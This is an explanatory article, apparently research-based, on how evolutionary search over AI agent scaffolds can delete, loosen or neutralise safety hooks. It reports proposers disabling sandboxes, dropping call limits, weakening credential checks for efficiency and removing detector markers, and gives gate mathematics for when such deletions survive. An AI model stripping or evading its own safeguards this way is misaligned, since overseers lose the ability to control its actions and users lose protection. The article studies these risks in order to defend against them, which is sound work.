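# Can evolutionary search over agent scaffolds remove the agents' own safety hooks?

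## Agent scaffolds, safety hooks and the search loop

An AI agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets it act. The model by itself only turns text into text. The scaffold gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and ends the run. It consists of the prompts, tools, workflow code, memory rules and settings around a fixed model. Many sources call the scaffold a harness, and *VERSE* (2026), a paper on automatic scaffold improvement, describes an agent as a model wrapped in one.

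The scaffold has a large effect on what an agent can do. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark between scaffolds around the same model. Engineers at first tuned scaffolds by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also used search programs, which change a scaffold, test the new version on a set of tasks, keep the versions that do well and repeat the process from those. The search doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that its training produced. *AutoDesign* (2026), which applies such a search to design agents, cites the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) for this separation of model from scaffold.

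Safety measures are often part of the scaffold too. Addy Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) lists hooks and sandboxes (closed environments that isolate a program from the rest of the computer) as parts of a harness, alongside prompts and tools. So a search that can rewrite the scaffold may also be able to rewrite its safety measures, and it is not obvious what happens to them after a few dozen rounds.

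### A small coding agent and four hooks

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts its search from a small agent with two tools. One runs commands in a Bash shell, a text interface for starting programs and handling files. The other views, creates and overwrites files. A single prompt gives the model the location of a code repository, a description of the problem to fix and the way to run the repository's tests. The agent then runs in a loop in which the model writes a tool call and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the conversation. The prompt, the tool descriptions and the loop are all text and Python code in one folder.

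A safety hook is code or an instruction in the scaffold that blocks, limits, requires permission for or records an action. Suppose an engineer adds four hooks to this agent.

The first is a permission check in code. The documentation of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, includes a short script that checks a shell command before it runs and returns "deny" if the command contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. A second script, in Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, compares a file's path with a list of protected names and blocks the edit if there is a match. These checks run every time, whatever the model writes.

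The second hook is a written rule in the prompt, such as "never delete files outside the repository". It takes one line to add and works only to the extent that the model follows it. The DGM's starting agent has a mild rule like this in the description of its Bash tool, which says to avoid commands with very large output.

The third hook is a log. After every tool call, the scaffold adds a line to a file with the time, the tool and the command. Anthropic gives a similar example, a hook that records each change to the agent's settings files with a timestamp and a path. A log doesn't block any action by itself, and it is useful only if somebody reads it.

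The last hook is a limit on time, steps or spending. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) explains that mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal open-source coding agent, ends its run with an error named "LimitsExceeded" once it reaches its cost or step limit. Limits look the least like safety measures and are easy to change, since they are often a single number. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models improve other agents' scaffolds. One of its starting agents, about 130 lines long, had a limit of 24 turns, and a later version in the paper's sample run has a limit of 30. The original limit was not there to prevent harm, so raising it was harmless, but the same edit to a safety limit would look no different.

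### One turn of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known search of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI published in 2025. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the DGM makes each change first and then tests the result on a benchmark.

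A turn begins with the archive, the stored set of earlier versions from which the loop picks the next parent. At the start it holds only the small agent described above. The loop draws parents at random, with a weight for each version of

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of benchmark tasks that the version solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours versions that the loop has not yet used much. A childless version that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, against about 0.05 for a childless version that solves a fifth. Once the better one has nine working children, its weight has also fallen to 0.05. Versions with a perfect score drop out of the draw, and every other version keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

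Next, OpenAI's model o1 analyzes a task that the parent failed. It receives the parent's code, the log of the task, the patch the parent produced, and the benchmark's own tests with their results. o1 is prompted to give one detailed plan for improving the agent's general coding ability. It writes its answer as a GitHub issue, which programmers use to report a bug or request a feature.

The parent then gets this issue as an ordinary coding task, except that the repository to be changed is its own code. The edited copy is the child. Below, "the proposer" means the language model that writes the next change to the scaffold. In the DGM, two models share this role: o1 chooses the change, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running inside the parent's scaffold, writes it. The DGM's editable surface, meaning the parts of the scaffold that the search can change, is the agent's whole codebase, but not the archive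 or the rule for drawing parents. Ursekar and colleagues' benchmark has a similarly wide surface, where the proposer may edit, add or delete any file apart from a few fixed paths. The same rules apply to prompts, tool definitions, control flow and any permission checks in those files.

The child now takes the benchmark in stages, to save money. It gets 10 tasks at first and 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a child gets a further 140 if it has solved over 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive. The result is the score (also called fitness), the number by which the loop ranks versions. Ursekar and colleagues write the general form as

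$$\mathcal{E}(H)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[V(\tau,x)\right]$$

where H is the scaffold, x a task, τ one run of the agent on that task and V a checking program that gives the run a mark between 0 and 1. The formula has no separate term for safety. If V checks only whether the task is solved, a hook can affect the score only by making the agent solve more tasks or fewer.

At the end of each turn, the DGM adds the child to its archive if the child's code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children met this condition, and the loop discarded the rest. Many search loops have an acceptance gate, a rule that keeps or rejects a changed version by comparing it with its parent, but the DGM doesn't. It uses scores only later, when it draws parents. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to keep mediocre versions that might lead to better ones. Two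 versions in the lineage of their best SWE-bench agent, the chain of ancestors from the starting scaffold to that agent, scored worse than their parents. Because code editing is the only ability a child must keep to enter the archive, a child without the `rm -rf` check would enter as easily as a child with it.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations, creating one new agent in each and keeping the models frozen. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, cost about $22,000, and raised the score from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Without the archive, when each new agent was built from the latest working one, the SWE-bench score reached 23.0%. With an archive but a fixed agent making all the changes, it reached 39.0%. The useful changes were ordinary: viewing a file by line ranges, replacing a string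 instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

These scores are out of date because they come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, for Polyglot, o3-mini, but the evolved scaffold also helped a newer model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in it, the model solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. This suggests that evolved scaffolds can be reused with newer models, but any missing safety hook would carry over too.

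### From evolved prompts to evolved scaffolds

The DGM belongs to a family of methods that have come to edit more of the agent over time. The earliest changed only prompts. Promptbreeder (2023) uses a language model to mutate a population of prompts, along with the instructions for mutating them. GEPA has a model comment on what went wrong in a run and uses the comments to guide an evolutionary search over text. Systems like these leave the surrounding program fixed, so the search can change a safety rule written in a prompt but usually not a check written in code.

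A second group searches over workflows, the code that determines which model calls happen and in what order. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a fixed agent programs new agents, drawing on an archive of its earlier designs. AFlow runs a tree search over workflows and gives more trials to the more promising branches.

Some agents rewrite their own code. STOP starts with a simple program that improves other programs and applies it to itself. Gödel Agent uses one system both to solve tasks and to modify that system, and the DGM adds the archive. In the DGM, the step that writes the improvement instructions is fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes in one program, where both can be edited.

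Most scaffold optimizers from 2026 give the work to a full coding agent. The agent in *Meta-Harness* can read the code, scores and run records of every earlier version, and it reads a median of 82 files per round in the most demanding setting. The DGM's proposer works mainly from the chosen parent's code and logs, which *HGM-Dual* (2026) criticizes as too narrow. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tunes the whole scaffold at once instead of one part at a time, and reports a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the model unchanged. *HarnessFlow* (2026) lists several more optimizers, including PRISM, which works on prompts and on guarded code at the boundary between the model and its tools, where a permission check also sits. The optimizer in *VERSE* also revises its own prompts, tools and hooks between rounds. *VERSE* uses "hook" for any code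 that runs at a set point, safety-related or not, but it explicitly includes hooks among the things a search may change.

### What it would mean for a hook to be gone

Suppose a starting scaffold has a working safety hook inside the editable surface, and the search loop ranks versions by a score for solving tasks. Measuring whether the hook survives takes two quantities, because the search produces an archive of versions and a hook can be present without doing anything. Let f be the share of stored versions that still contain the hook, and let e be the share of forbidden actions that the hook stops in a given version.

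The highest-scoring version can lack the hook even if f is close to 1, which matters because people are most likely to use that version. Suppose a DGM run leaves 40 versions in the archive and 39 of them still have the `rm -rf` check. If the fortieth has the top score, the checks in the other 39 do little to protect the people who use it.

The check can also disappear from most versions, so that f is low, while the best version keeps it. This could happen if an early ancestor lost the check and had many descendants, and the best version came from another branch. Nobody who installed the best version would notice the loss. But a search that continued from that archive would often start from a parent without the check, and that parent's descendants would also lack it unless a later change restored it.

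The hook can also stay in every version but lose its effect, with f at 1 and e near 0. An inspection of the files finds the script, yet the forbidden action goes through. For example, Anthropic's protected-files script checks calls to the two tools that edit and write files, but Anthropic warns that the agent can still change the same files through shell commands. If a search adds a new editing tool that the script does not check, the same gap opens without any change to the script. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a related failure in a side experiment with the DGM, in which some versions removed the markers that a detector of faked tool use relied on.

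Each outcome needs different evidence. Reading one scaffold is enough to detect the first, but detecting the second means going through the archive. Detecting the third requires running the agent, having it attempt the forbidden action and checking whether anything stops it.

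## Where the edits come from

In a scaffold search, a language model proposes changes and a selection rule determines which ones are kept. Unlike biological mutations, which arise without regard to what the organism needs, these changes can be directed at a particular part of the scaffold. The model may target a safety hook, for instance because the logs include a permission check stopping a command, or because the instructions ask for a shorter scaffold. It may also drop the hook by accident while rewriting something else, and the search keeps the result because it scores well. Better instructions might prevent targeted removals, but they do much less to prevent the search from keeping accidental ones that score well.

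### How a language model differs from random mutation

A random change to a program almost always breaks it. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 tried to improve code by writing genetic algorithms. Many of these mutated programs by changing random characters or lines, which had almost no chance of working. The better ones asked a language model to write the mutations. By comparison, about half of the DGM's edits produce a working agent.

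A language model can also read about past failures and the goal of the search before it proposes an edit, and habits from its training influence what it proposes. An engineer can tell it to leave part of the scaffold unchanged, an instruction that random mutation can't take into account.

In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues tested whether a warning comment would keep a model from disabling a sandbox. Their starting program ran new code in a sandbox, with the setting `use_sandbox=True`. They had GPT-4 write 10,000 independent improvements of the program and counted those that contained `use_sandbox=False` or a command that runs code directly. The rate was 0.42%, and it was 0.46% when they added the comment "DO NOT CHANGE" to the sandbox line. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the rate was 0.12% without the warning and 0.17% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4's comments in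 the code gave efficiency or something similar as the reason for the change.

These are old models, and the measurement covers single edits with no selection afterwards. The 0.42% rate is low, but a search makes many edits. If the rate applied independently to each of the 80 edits in a DGM run, the chance that at least one dropped the sandbox would be about 29%.

The same experiments show both ways of losing a safeguard in one system. The starting program at first contained written limits on the number of model calls, and GPT-4 often left these out of its revisions for "simplification". When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits, most early versions followed them anyway. But the versions that ignored them performed better, so the search picked those.

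### Testing whether edits are aimed

If failure feedback directs a proposer's edits, each edit should help most with the failure that prompted it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) tests this on the public logs of six DGM runs. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who asked whether bacteria become resistant to a virus in response to exposure or through mutations that occur regardless of it.

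The test works because the DGM draws the failed task that it shows to o1 at random from the parent's failures. (On SWE-bench it sometimes assigns a general goal instead, and the test leaves those edits out.) Suppose the parent failed 30 tasks and the child solves 3 of them. If the edit had nothing to do with the task that o1 saw, that task is no more likely than the others to be among the 3, so the chance that the child solves it is 0.1. For edit number m, the chance is

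$$q_m=\frac{1}{|F_m|}\sum_{t\in F_m}Y_m(t)$$

where F_m is the set of the parent's failures on which the loop also tested the child, and Y_m(t) is 1 if the child solves task t and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of q_m over all edits is the number of targets that they would repair by luck.

In the logs, 145 edits produced a working child that was tested on the edit's target, the failure shown to o1. These edits repaired 12 targets, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the targets and 11.6% for the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). So there is no sign that showing o1 a failure made an edit more likely to repair it. The sample was large enough that if the edits had repaired their targets 8 percentage points more often than chance, the test would have detected it with a probability of 0.89.

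The text of the proposals fits this result. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three failures from two code repositories with the same suggestion: let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Each time, o1 seems to have drawn on the same existing picture of a good coding agent. The prompt also asked for general improvements, and the model that wrote the code was never shown the failure.

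Selection among edits that are as often harmful as helpful is enough to explain the DGM's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. The average edit changed the score by 1.1 points, and a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Rong He simulated the run with edits whose true effect was zero on average but varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The simulation used the DGM's rules for drawing parents and admitting children, with the share of working children and the measurement noise estimated from the logs. Over 2,000 simulated runs, the median best score was 51%, against 50% in the real run, and 90% of the runs ended between 37% and 65%.

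The simulation doesn't show that selection was the whole explanation, because its settings come from the same runs that it reproduces and its 90% range is wide. For the run without an archive, the simulated best score of 0.24 is also close to the real 0.23, but that simulation assumed edits had no real effect, so a flat line was almost the only result it could produce.

The test also cannot detect an edit that repairs all failures equally, and this limit matters more for safety hooks. Suppose a permission check blocked some necessary command in every failed task. A proposer that deleted the check for that reason would repair the target failure and the others equally, so the test would count the edit as unaimed. Rong He makes the general point that this measure cannot detect the removal of a shared cause. The study also did not look at safety hooks, and all its logs come from one system with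 two models that are now old. It does establish that a scaffold search can make large gains without a proposer that understands which part of the scaffold causes which failure. Such a search could remove a hook that lowers the score without any human or model having singled it out.

### What an editor keeps when it rewrites

Language models can target their edits at a specific failure when they see it directly. In a controlled experiment, Rong He had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, revise a short list of instructions that it followed when answering 180 reasoning questions. When shown one failed question and its correct answer, the model fixed that question in 14 of 27 revisions, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. A second experiment compared showing the model the failed question itself with showing it a different failure of the same type. Seeing the question itself made a clear difference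 for Qwen3-4B but not for Phi-4-mini, another small model.

The aimed edits lowered the total score by 19.0 points on average, because they broke 31% of the answers that had been correct. More than half of the broken answers failed on form, for example because they ran past the length limit or left out the required answer line. One line of the instructions had controlled length and format. The editor's prompt included an instruction to keep the rules for the final answer, but only 9 of 27 revisions kept that line word for word. The revisions that kept it lost 4.9 points on average, and the ones that rewrote it lost 26.0. The editor mostly rewrote the whole list to fix one question, which changed this line too, though it had no reason to target the line.

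In another part of the experiment, Rong He added three wrong rules to the instructions, one of which turned out to have no effect on the answers. A search loop cannot distinguish such a rule from a safety hook that never affects the benchmark. When the editor was shown a specific failure, it usually changed only the rule it identified as the likely cause, and it removed the inert rule in 1 of 28 revisions. When it was given no evidence, or only the name of a weak category, it removed the inert rule in 7 of 10 revisions while rewriting the rest. The samples are small, but they suggest that a neutral hook is more likely to survive with a proposer that makes narrow repairs than with one that regularly rewrites everything.

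The editor could also defer too much to a written rule. One of the wrong rules required counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In 6 of 12 cases, the editor wrongly concluded that the model had failed to follow the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. This tendency would protect a safety rule written in a prompt, even one that lowers the score somewhat. But in 5 of 6 cases involving a rule about rounding, the editor kept the rule but made it apply "only if explicitly instructed".

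### When the proposer is asked to save effort

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) ran 411 scaffold-improvement loops. Most tested deletions that the researchers had planted, but in 18 loops a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, could propose any rewrite of the scaffold's text. Its instructions were to make the scaffold cheaper to run.

The agent worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with user accounts, and its notes contained login details. In some tasks the notes listed another user's working password, which the agent didn't need and should not have used. Four written safeguards covered this risk. One put the owner's name on each note. Under the other three, the agent could use a noted password only if it matched the user's own, had to check after logging in that it was in the right account, and was forbidden to act for anyone else.

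The proposer usually loosened safeguards and rarely deleted them. It most often loosened the check after login, which the original rule required before any other call. One rewritten version required the check only for a note "whose owner is uncertain or not clearly you", and told the agent to skip it for passwords from the user's own list. The check exists for cases in which the agent is wrong about whose password it has, but under this version it runs only if the agent already has doubts. With the rewritten rule as the only safeguard, the agent misused passwords in 63% of 30 test runs, compared with 38% for the original rule. The real gap is probably larger, because the measurement counted the check itself as misuse when the agent ran it in someone else's account.

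So and colleagues tested the weakened safeguards from the final scaffolds in the same way, one at a time. With the rewritten safeguards, the share of harmful runs was 19 percentage points higher than with the originals (95% interval 8 to 31). This average covers only three rewritten checks and leaves out five of the nine weakened safeguards, which had no usable rule left to test. If the missing checks and password rules are counted too, the increase is 32.5 points. Single edits rarely deleted a safeguard outright, but more than half of the weakened ones were effectively gone by the end. Six of the final scaffolds with weakened safety text still caused no measured harm with DeepSeek, because the agent in normal use also had the other safeguards.

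Of the ten edits to safety text that the loops accepted, seven relaxed a check, because most of the proposed edits did. The loops tested 42 edits to safety text, 29 of which relaxed a check. They accepted 7 of those 29 (24%) and 3 of the other 13 (23%), so selection showed practically no preference for weaker safeguards.

Selection still decided which relaxations survived, and it kept ones that improved performance. On fresh tasks, the ten accepted edits raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the rejected edits. The agent had at most 15 steps per task, so skipping a check could free a step for the task itself. The stated reason for the edits was efficiency, as in GPT-4's comments in 2023, but this time the gain was real. The proposer's titles for its edits include "Streamline credential verification" and "Conditional post-login identity check".

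The way the model proposes edits also matters. In a separate set of single proposals, So and colleagues used another model call to judge whether each edit weakened a safeguard. The judge flagged none of 40 edits that only added tips, 8 of 50 full rewrites, 11 of 50 edits that consolidated the text and 12 of 50 that aimed to cut costs. It was unreliable for full rewrites, where only one of the three flags that the researchers checked by hand was correct. All three flags they checked for cost-cutting edits were correct.

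In three comparison runs on the same environment, the optimizer GEPA received only the success score, with no request to save effort. It rewrote the password rules 45 times. The judge flagged 17 of these rewrites, but the researchers read them and found only two real relaxations, neither of which GEPA kept. Thirteen of the 17 had made a rule stricter. Three runs are few, and the researchers read only the flagged rewrites closely, so they may have missed some relaxations. Still, the request for a cheaper scaffold seems to account for much of the loosening in the 18 loops. Such requests are ordinary, since shorter prompts and fewer steps save money.

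### Would a capable agent protect its own hooks?

One might expect a more capable proposer to recognize a safeguard and refuse to weaken it. A theoretical argument seems to support this: an intelligent agent that can modify itself will protect its goals.

An early version concerns the DGM's namesake, the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes as a program with two main parts. One part acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs about the program itself. The program's goal is a utility function, for instance the expected sum of its future rewards:

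$$u=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T}r(\tau)\right]$$

Here t is the present, T is the end of the program's lifetime and r(τ) is the reward at time τ. Before rewriting any part of itself, the program must prove that doing so now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is, which includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. The program can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one.

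In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) extended the idea beyond theorem-proving programs and argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment for changing its goals.

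Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. It depends on how the agent evaluates its future. An agent that judges future events by whatever utility function it will have then should simply give itself one that is always at its maximum. An agent that doesn't realize that a modification will change its later behaviour is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident. Only an agent that foresees its changed behaviour and judges it by its present goal is safe from both. Such an agent values an action a after a history h as

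$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma\,V^{\pi'}_{\text{now}}(h')\right]$$

where h′ is the history after the action, π′ is the way of behaving that the action installs, V is the value of behaving that way from then on, and γ is a discount for later rewards. The subscripts show that the agent uses its present utility function throughout. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every later version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original goal.

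An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility. The 2016 theorem drops this assumption, so the agent may also make changes that leave its expected utility the same. These changes don't harm the goal, but the agent may keep or delete a safety hook that makes no difference to the goal.

The difficulty is that a hook is usually not part of the goal. It restricts how the agent may pursue the goal. If A is the set of actions open to the agent and B the set that the hook blocks, then

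$$\max_{a\in A\setminus B}\mathbb{E}[u(a)]\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}\mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

since taking options away cannot make the best remaining option better. An agent that always chooses well therefore never gains from the hook by its own standard, and it loses whenever the best action is a blocked one. Consider a hook that waits for a person's permission before the agent installs software, on a benchmark where no person is present. Every task that needs an installation fails. An agent whose goal is to solve tasks can remove the hook and keep its goal fully intact, and the goal is its reason for removing it. Real agents do make mistakes, so a hook can help them too. A ban on `rm -rf` may stop an agent from deleting its own work, and then the score itself favours the ban.

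The theoretical papers contain close parallels. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers may make an agent occasionally act at random to keep it from getting stuck with a wrong picture of the world. This typically lowers expected utility, so even their well-behaved agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Schmidhuber allows the Gödel machine to delete its own proof searcher, the part that blocks harmful rewrites. This can happen when repeating a single action as fast as possible earns the highest reward and searching for proofs only takes up time.

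A hook is covered if the agent's goal includes a penalty for the harm that the hook prevents. If the agent maximizes success minus λ times harm, removing the hook raises the total only if the gain in success is greater than λ times the added harm. The DGM's score has no harm term, so λ is zero. Training may have given the model that writes the edits something like a positive λ, and so a reason to keep the hook, but the model would also have to predict what its edit does. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of each modification, whereas many of the DGM's edits do not produce a working agent.

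In a search loop, the proposer also doesn't decide which versions become parents. The theorems are about an agent that chooses its own modifications by its own goal, whereas the DGM's choice of parents depends on benchmark scores. If a careful model removes a hook by mistake and the new version scores higher, that version tends to get more descendants, even if the model's goal was to keep the hook.

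## How the loop decides whether a deletion is kept

A proposed deletion of a hook reaches later versions only if the loop keeps it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loop usually will, because checks that validate inputs, filter outputs or verify permissions take time, add complexity and sometimes block an action that would have scored well. Versions without these checks score slightly higher, so the loop builds on them. This requires no attacker and no model with the goal of removing checks. The paper says that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". By its account, a 1% loss of compliance with safety rules in every generation compounds to a 40% loss after 50 generations.

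The argument holds only if the hook lowers the score, the score leaves out the harm the hook prevents, and the loop keeps a higher-scoring version when it finds one.

Whether a hook lowers the score depends on what the score measures. The DGM's score is the share of tasks solved, so a permission check that takes a few milliseconds doesn't change it, although Lin and colleagues often name delay as the drawback of hooks. Delay lowers the score only if the tasks have a time or step limit, or if the score includes speed or price. A check that blocks a command the agent needs does lower the score, because the task then fails.

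For "safety erosion through selection", Lin and colleagues cite *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which studied several ways in which self-improving agents become less safe but did not test the whole chain. In one experiment, agents built a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely. In many of the unsafe cases the tool was vulnerable from the start, and in the others the agent used a sound tool carelessly, so none of them involved a search removing a check.

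In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had AFlow, the workflow search described earlier, optimize a coding workflow for 20 rounds. The system refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code before the search and 5.6% after it. The starting workflow was a single step that wrote an answer, so it contained no hook that the search could delete. The search added a step that generated three answers and chose one. This step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. So a search that scores only task success can make an agent less safe, but here it did so by adding a step.

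Lin and colleagues also point out, correctly, that safety code in the DGM has no special protection, but this is a description of the design, not a measurement. In their case study, they fed 40 attacks to two agent systems and checked whether the attacks persisted, but versions did not compete on score. The 2023 STOP experiments are better evidence for the argument because versions that ignored the written limits on model calls performed better and the search picked them.

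### A precedent in automated program repair

Evolutionary search had already deleted useful code in automated program repair. GenProg, a well-known example, deleted, inserted or swapped statements in a buggy program. It accepted a variant as a patch if the variant passed every test in a set, including at least one that the original program failed because of the bug.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examines the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Most of the patches didn't produce the right outputs on the tests, but were accepted because the scripts that checked them had errors. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Some introduced security vulnerabilities. GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 bugs, but Qi and colleagues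 found correct patches for only 2 of them. They then built Kali, a repair system that can only delete functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as each of the other three.

Deletion worked so well because a function that crashes stops crashing once the program no longer runs it. If no test covers the function's purpose, the patch passes. All three conditions of the selection argument hold here: the code interfered with a test, the tests didn't measure the code's usefulness, and the gate accepted any patch that passed. The same argument applies to a safety hook only if the hook interferes with a task. GenProg also chose its edits mostly at random, and deletion is one of the few random edits that often leave a working program. A language model can raise a score in many other ways.

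### How a gate treats a deletion

Many loops compare a changed version with its parent on a batch of tasks. Let g be the true gain from the change, meaning the share of all such tasks that the child solves minus the share that the parent solves. On a single task, the difference between them is 1 if only the child solves it, −1 if only the parent does and 0 otherwise. Let s be the standard deviation of this difference and n the number of tasks in the batch. The measured gain then has a typical error of s/√n, and

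$$z=\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{s}$$

is the true gain in units of that error.

A greedy gate accepts the child if it solves more tasks than the parent. A significance gate also requires that an improvement of this size would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the change had no effect. So and colleagues, who tested the formulas in controlled deletion experiments, give the chances of acceptance as

$$P_{\text{greedy}}\approx\Phi(z),\qquad P_{\text{significance}}\approx\Phi(z-1.645)$$

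where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The number 1.645 is the point that such a variable exceeds 5% of the time.

If deleting the earlier example's hook, which waits for permission to install software when no person is present, gives g = 0.15 and s = 0.5, the child gains about 21% of all benchmark tasks and loses about 6%. The gained tasks are ones that the parent fails to solve or solves only sometimes, by luck. The last column of the table gives the gain at which the significance gate accepts a change half the time.

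| Tasks in the batch | z | Greedy gate accepts | Significance gate accepts | Gain accepted half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.34 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 120 | 3.29 | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

A larger batch of tasks helps the significance gate distinguish real gains from noise, but it also makes the hook more likely to be deleted, because removing the hook really does raise the score. With 20 tasks, a hook that lowers the score by 8 points usually survives because the gate can't distinguish that loss from noise. With 120 tasks, the gate accepts the deletion about half the time. As the batch grows further, the gate also accepts deletions of hooks that lower the score by less, since the smallest detectable gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks.

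The formula for the significance gate is too lenient when batches are small. An exact test, such as the McNemar test that So and colleagues use, counts only the tasks on which parent and child differ, and computes how often a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided. Suppose the child gains 8 tasks out of 40 and loses 2. The normal approximation gives 1.90, which is above 1.645, so the child passes. But the probability of at least 8 heads in 10 fair coin flips is 5.5%, which is above the 5% threshold, so the child fails the exact test. Even a child that loses no tasks has to gain at least five to pass. In the earlier deletion example, the deletion passes the exact test with a probability of about 0.18 at 20 tasks and 0.46 at 40, compared with 0.38 and 0.60 under the normal approximation. The difference is small by 120 tasks.

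Strict tests on small batches protect hooks, but they also block most of the useful edits. At 20 tasks, the approximate significance gate accepts a real 5-point improvement only about 12% of the time. Anyone who wants the search to make progress has a reason to loosen the gate or enlarge the batch.

Some hooks raise the score, as the ban on `rm -rf` may do, but the greedy gate can still accept their deletion because it accepts any measured improvement. If removing the ban lowers the true score by 5 points, then with 40 tasks and the same s, the greedy gate accepts the deletion about 26% of the time, compared with about 1% for the significance gate.

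### Selection and drift

The permission hook disappears by selection, as its deletion spreads because it raises the score. A hook can also disappear by drift, when deleting it barely affects the score, so z is near 0 and noise determines whether the deletion is kept. The idea of drift comes from genetics. In 1968 Motoo Kimura proposed that most molecular changes that spread through a species do so by chance, because they make no difference to survival. In 1973 Tomoko Ohta extended this to slightly harmful changes, which can spread in small populations because luck outweighs a small disadvantage. A small batch of tasks acts like a small population, because luck can outweigh a small loss in score.

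At z = 0, where deleting a hook has no expected effect on the score, a greedy gate accepts the deletion slightly less than half the time because it rejects ties. With 40 tasks and s = 0.5, So and colleagues' correction for ties puts the acceptance rate at about 0.44, so the hook has an 18% chance of surviving three separate proposals to delete it. A significance gate accepts each such proposal at most 5% of the time. This slows drift but doesn't stop it, and the chance of losing the hook can reach 64% after 20 proposals.

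One careless rewrite can delete a hook. Drift could in principle also bring it back, but only if a proposer writes it again, and a proposer that works from the current version and its failed tasks may have no record of it. So even a loop that selects neither for nor against a hook tends to lose it over time. The speed depends on how often the proposer suggests deletions, which the formulas treat as an input.

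*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyzes a case where every proposal lowers the agent's true performance by the same small amount. If the loop draws a fresh batch of tasks each time, a greedy gate still accepts some proposals, so true performance falls even though every accepted change showed a measured gain. The loop accepts more of these changes if it tries more candidates per round, and fewer if it uses more tasks.

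A hook that doesn't affect the score can also disappear together with a useful change, because the gate scores the whole edit and language models often rewrite several things at once. Suppose an edit adds a better file viewer that raises the score by 15 points and also drops a log that has no effect on the score. The table above then applies to the whole edit, with a gain of 0.15. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a neutral mutation spreads because it sits next to a beneficial one. A larger batch makes losing the log more likely here.

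### An archive without a gate

The DGM has no such gate, so a deletion's effect on the score changes only the agent's chance of being picked as a parent, which is higher for agents with high scores and few children.

Suppose a version with a hook scores 0.40, a version without it scores 0.43, and neither has a working child yet. Their weights are then 0.269 and 0.332, so the version without the hook is about 1.23 times as likely to become a parent. Once that version has a working child, its weight halves to 0.166, and the version with the hook is temporarily more likely to be chosen.

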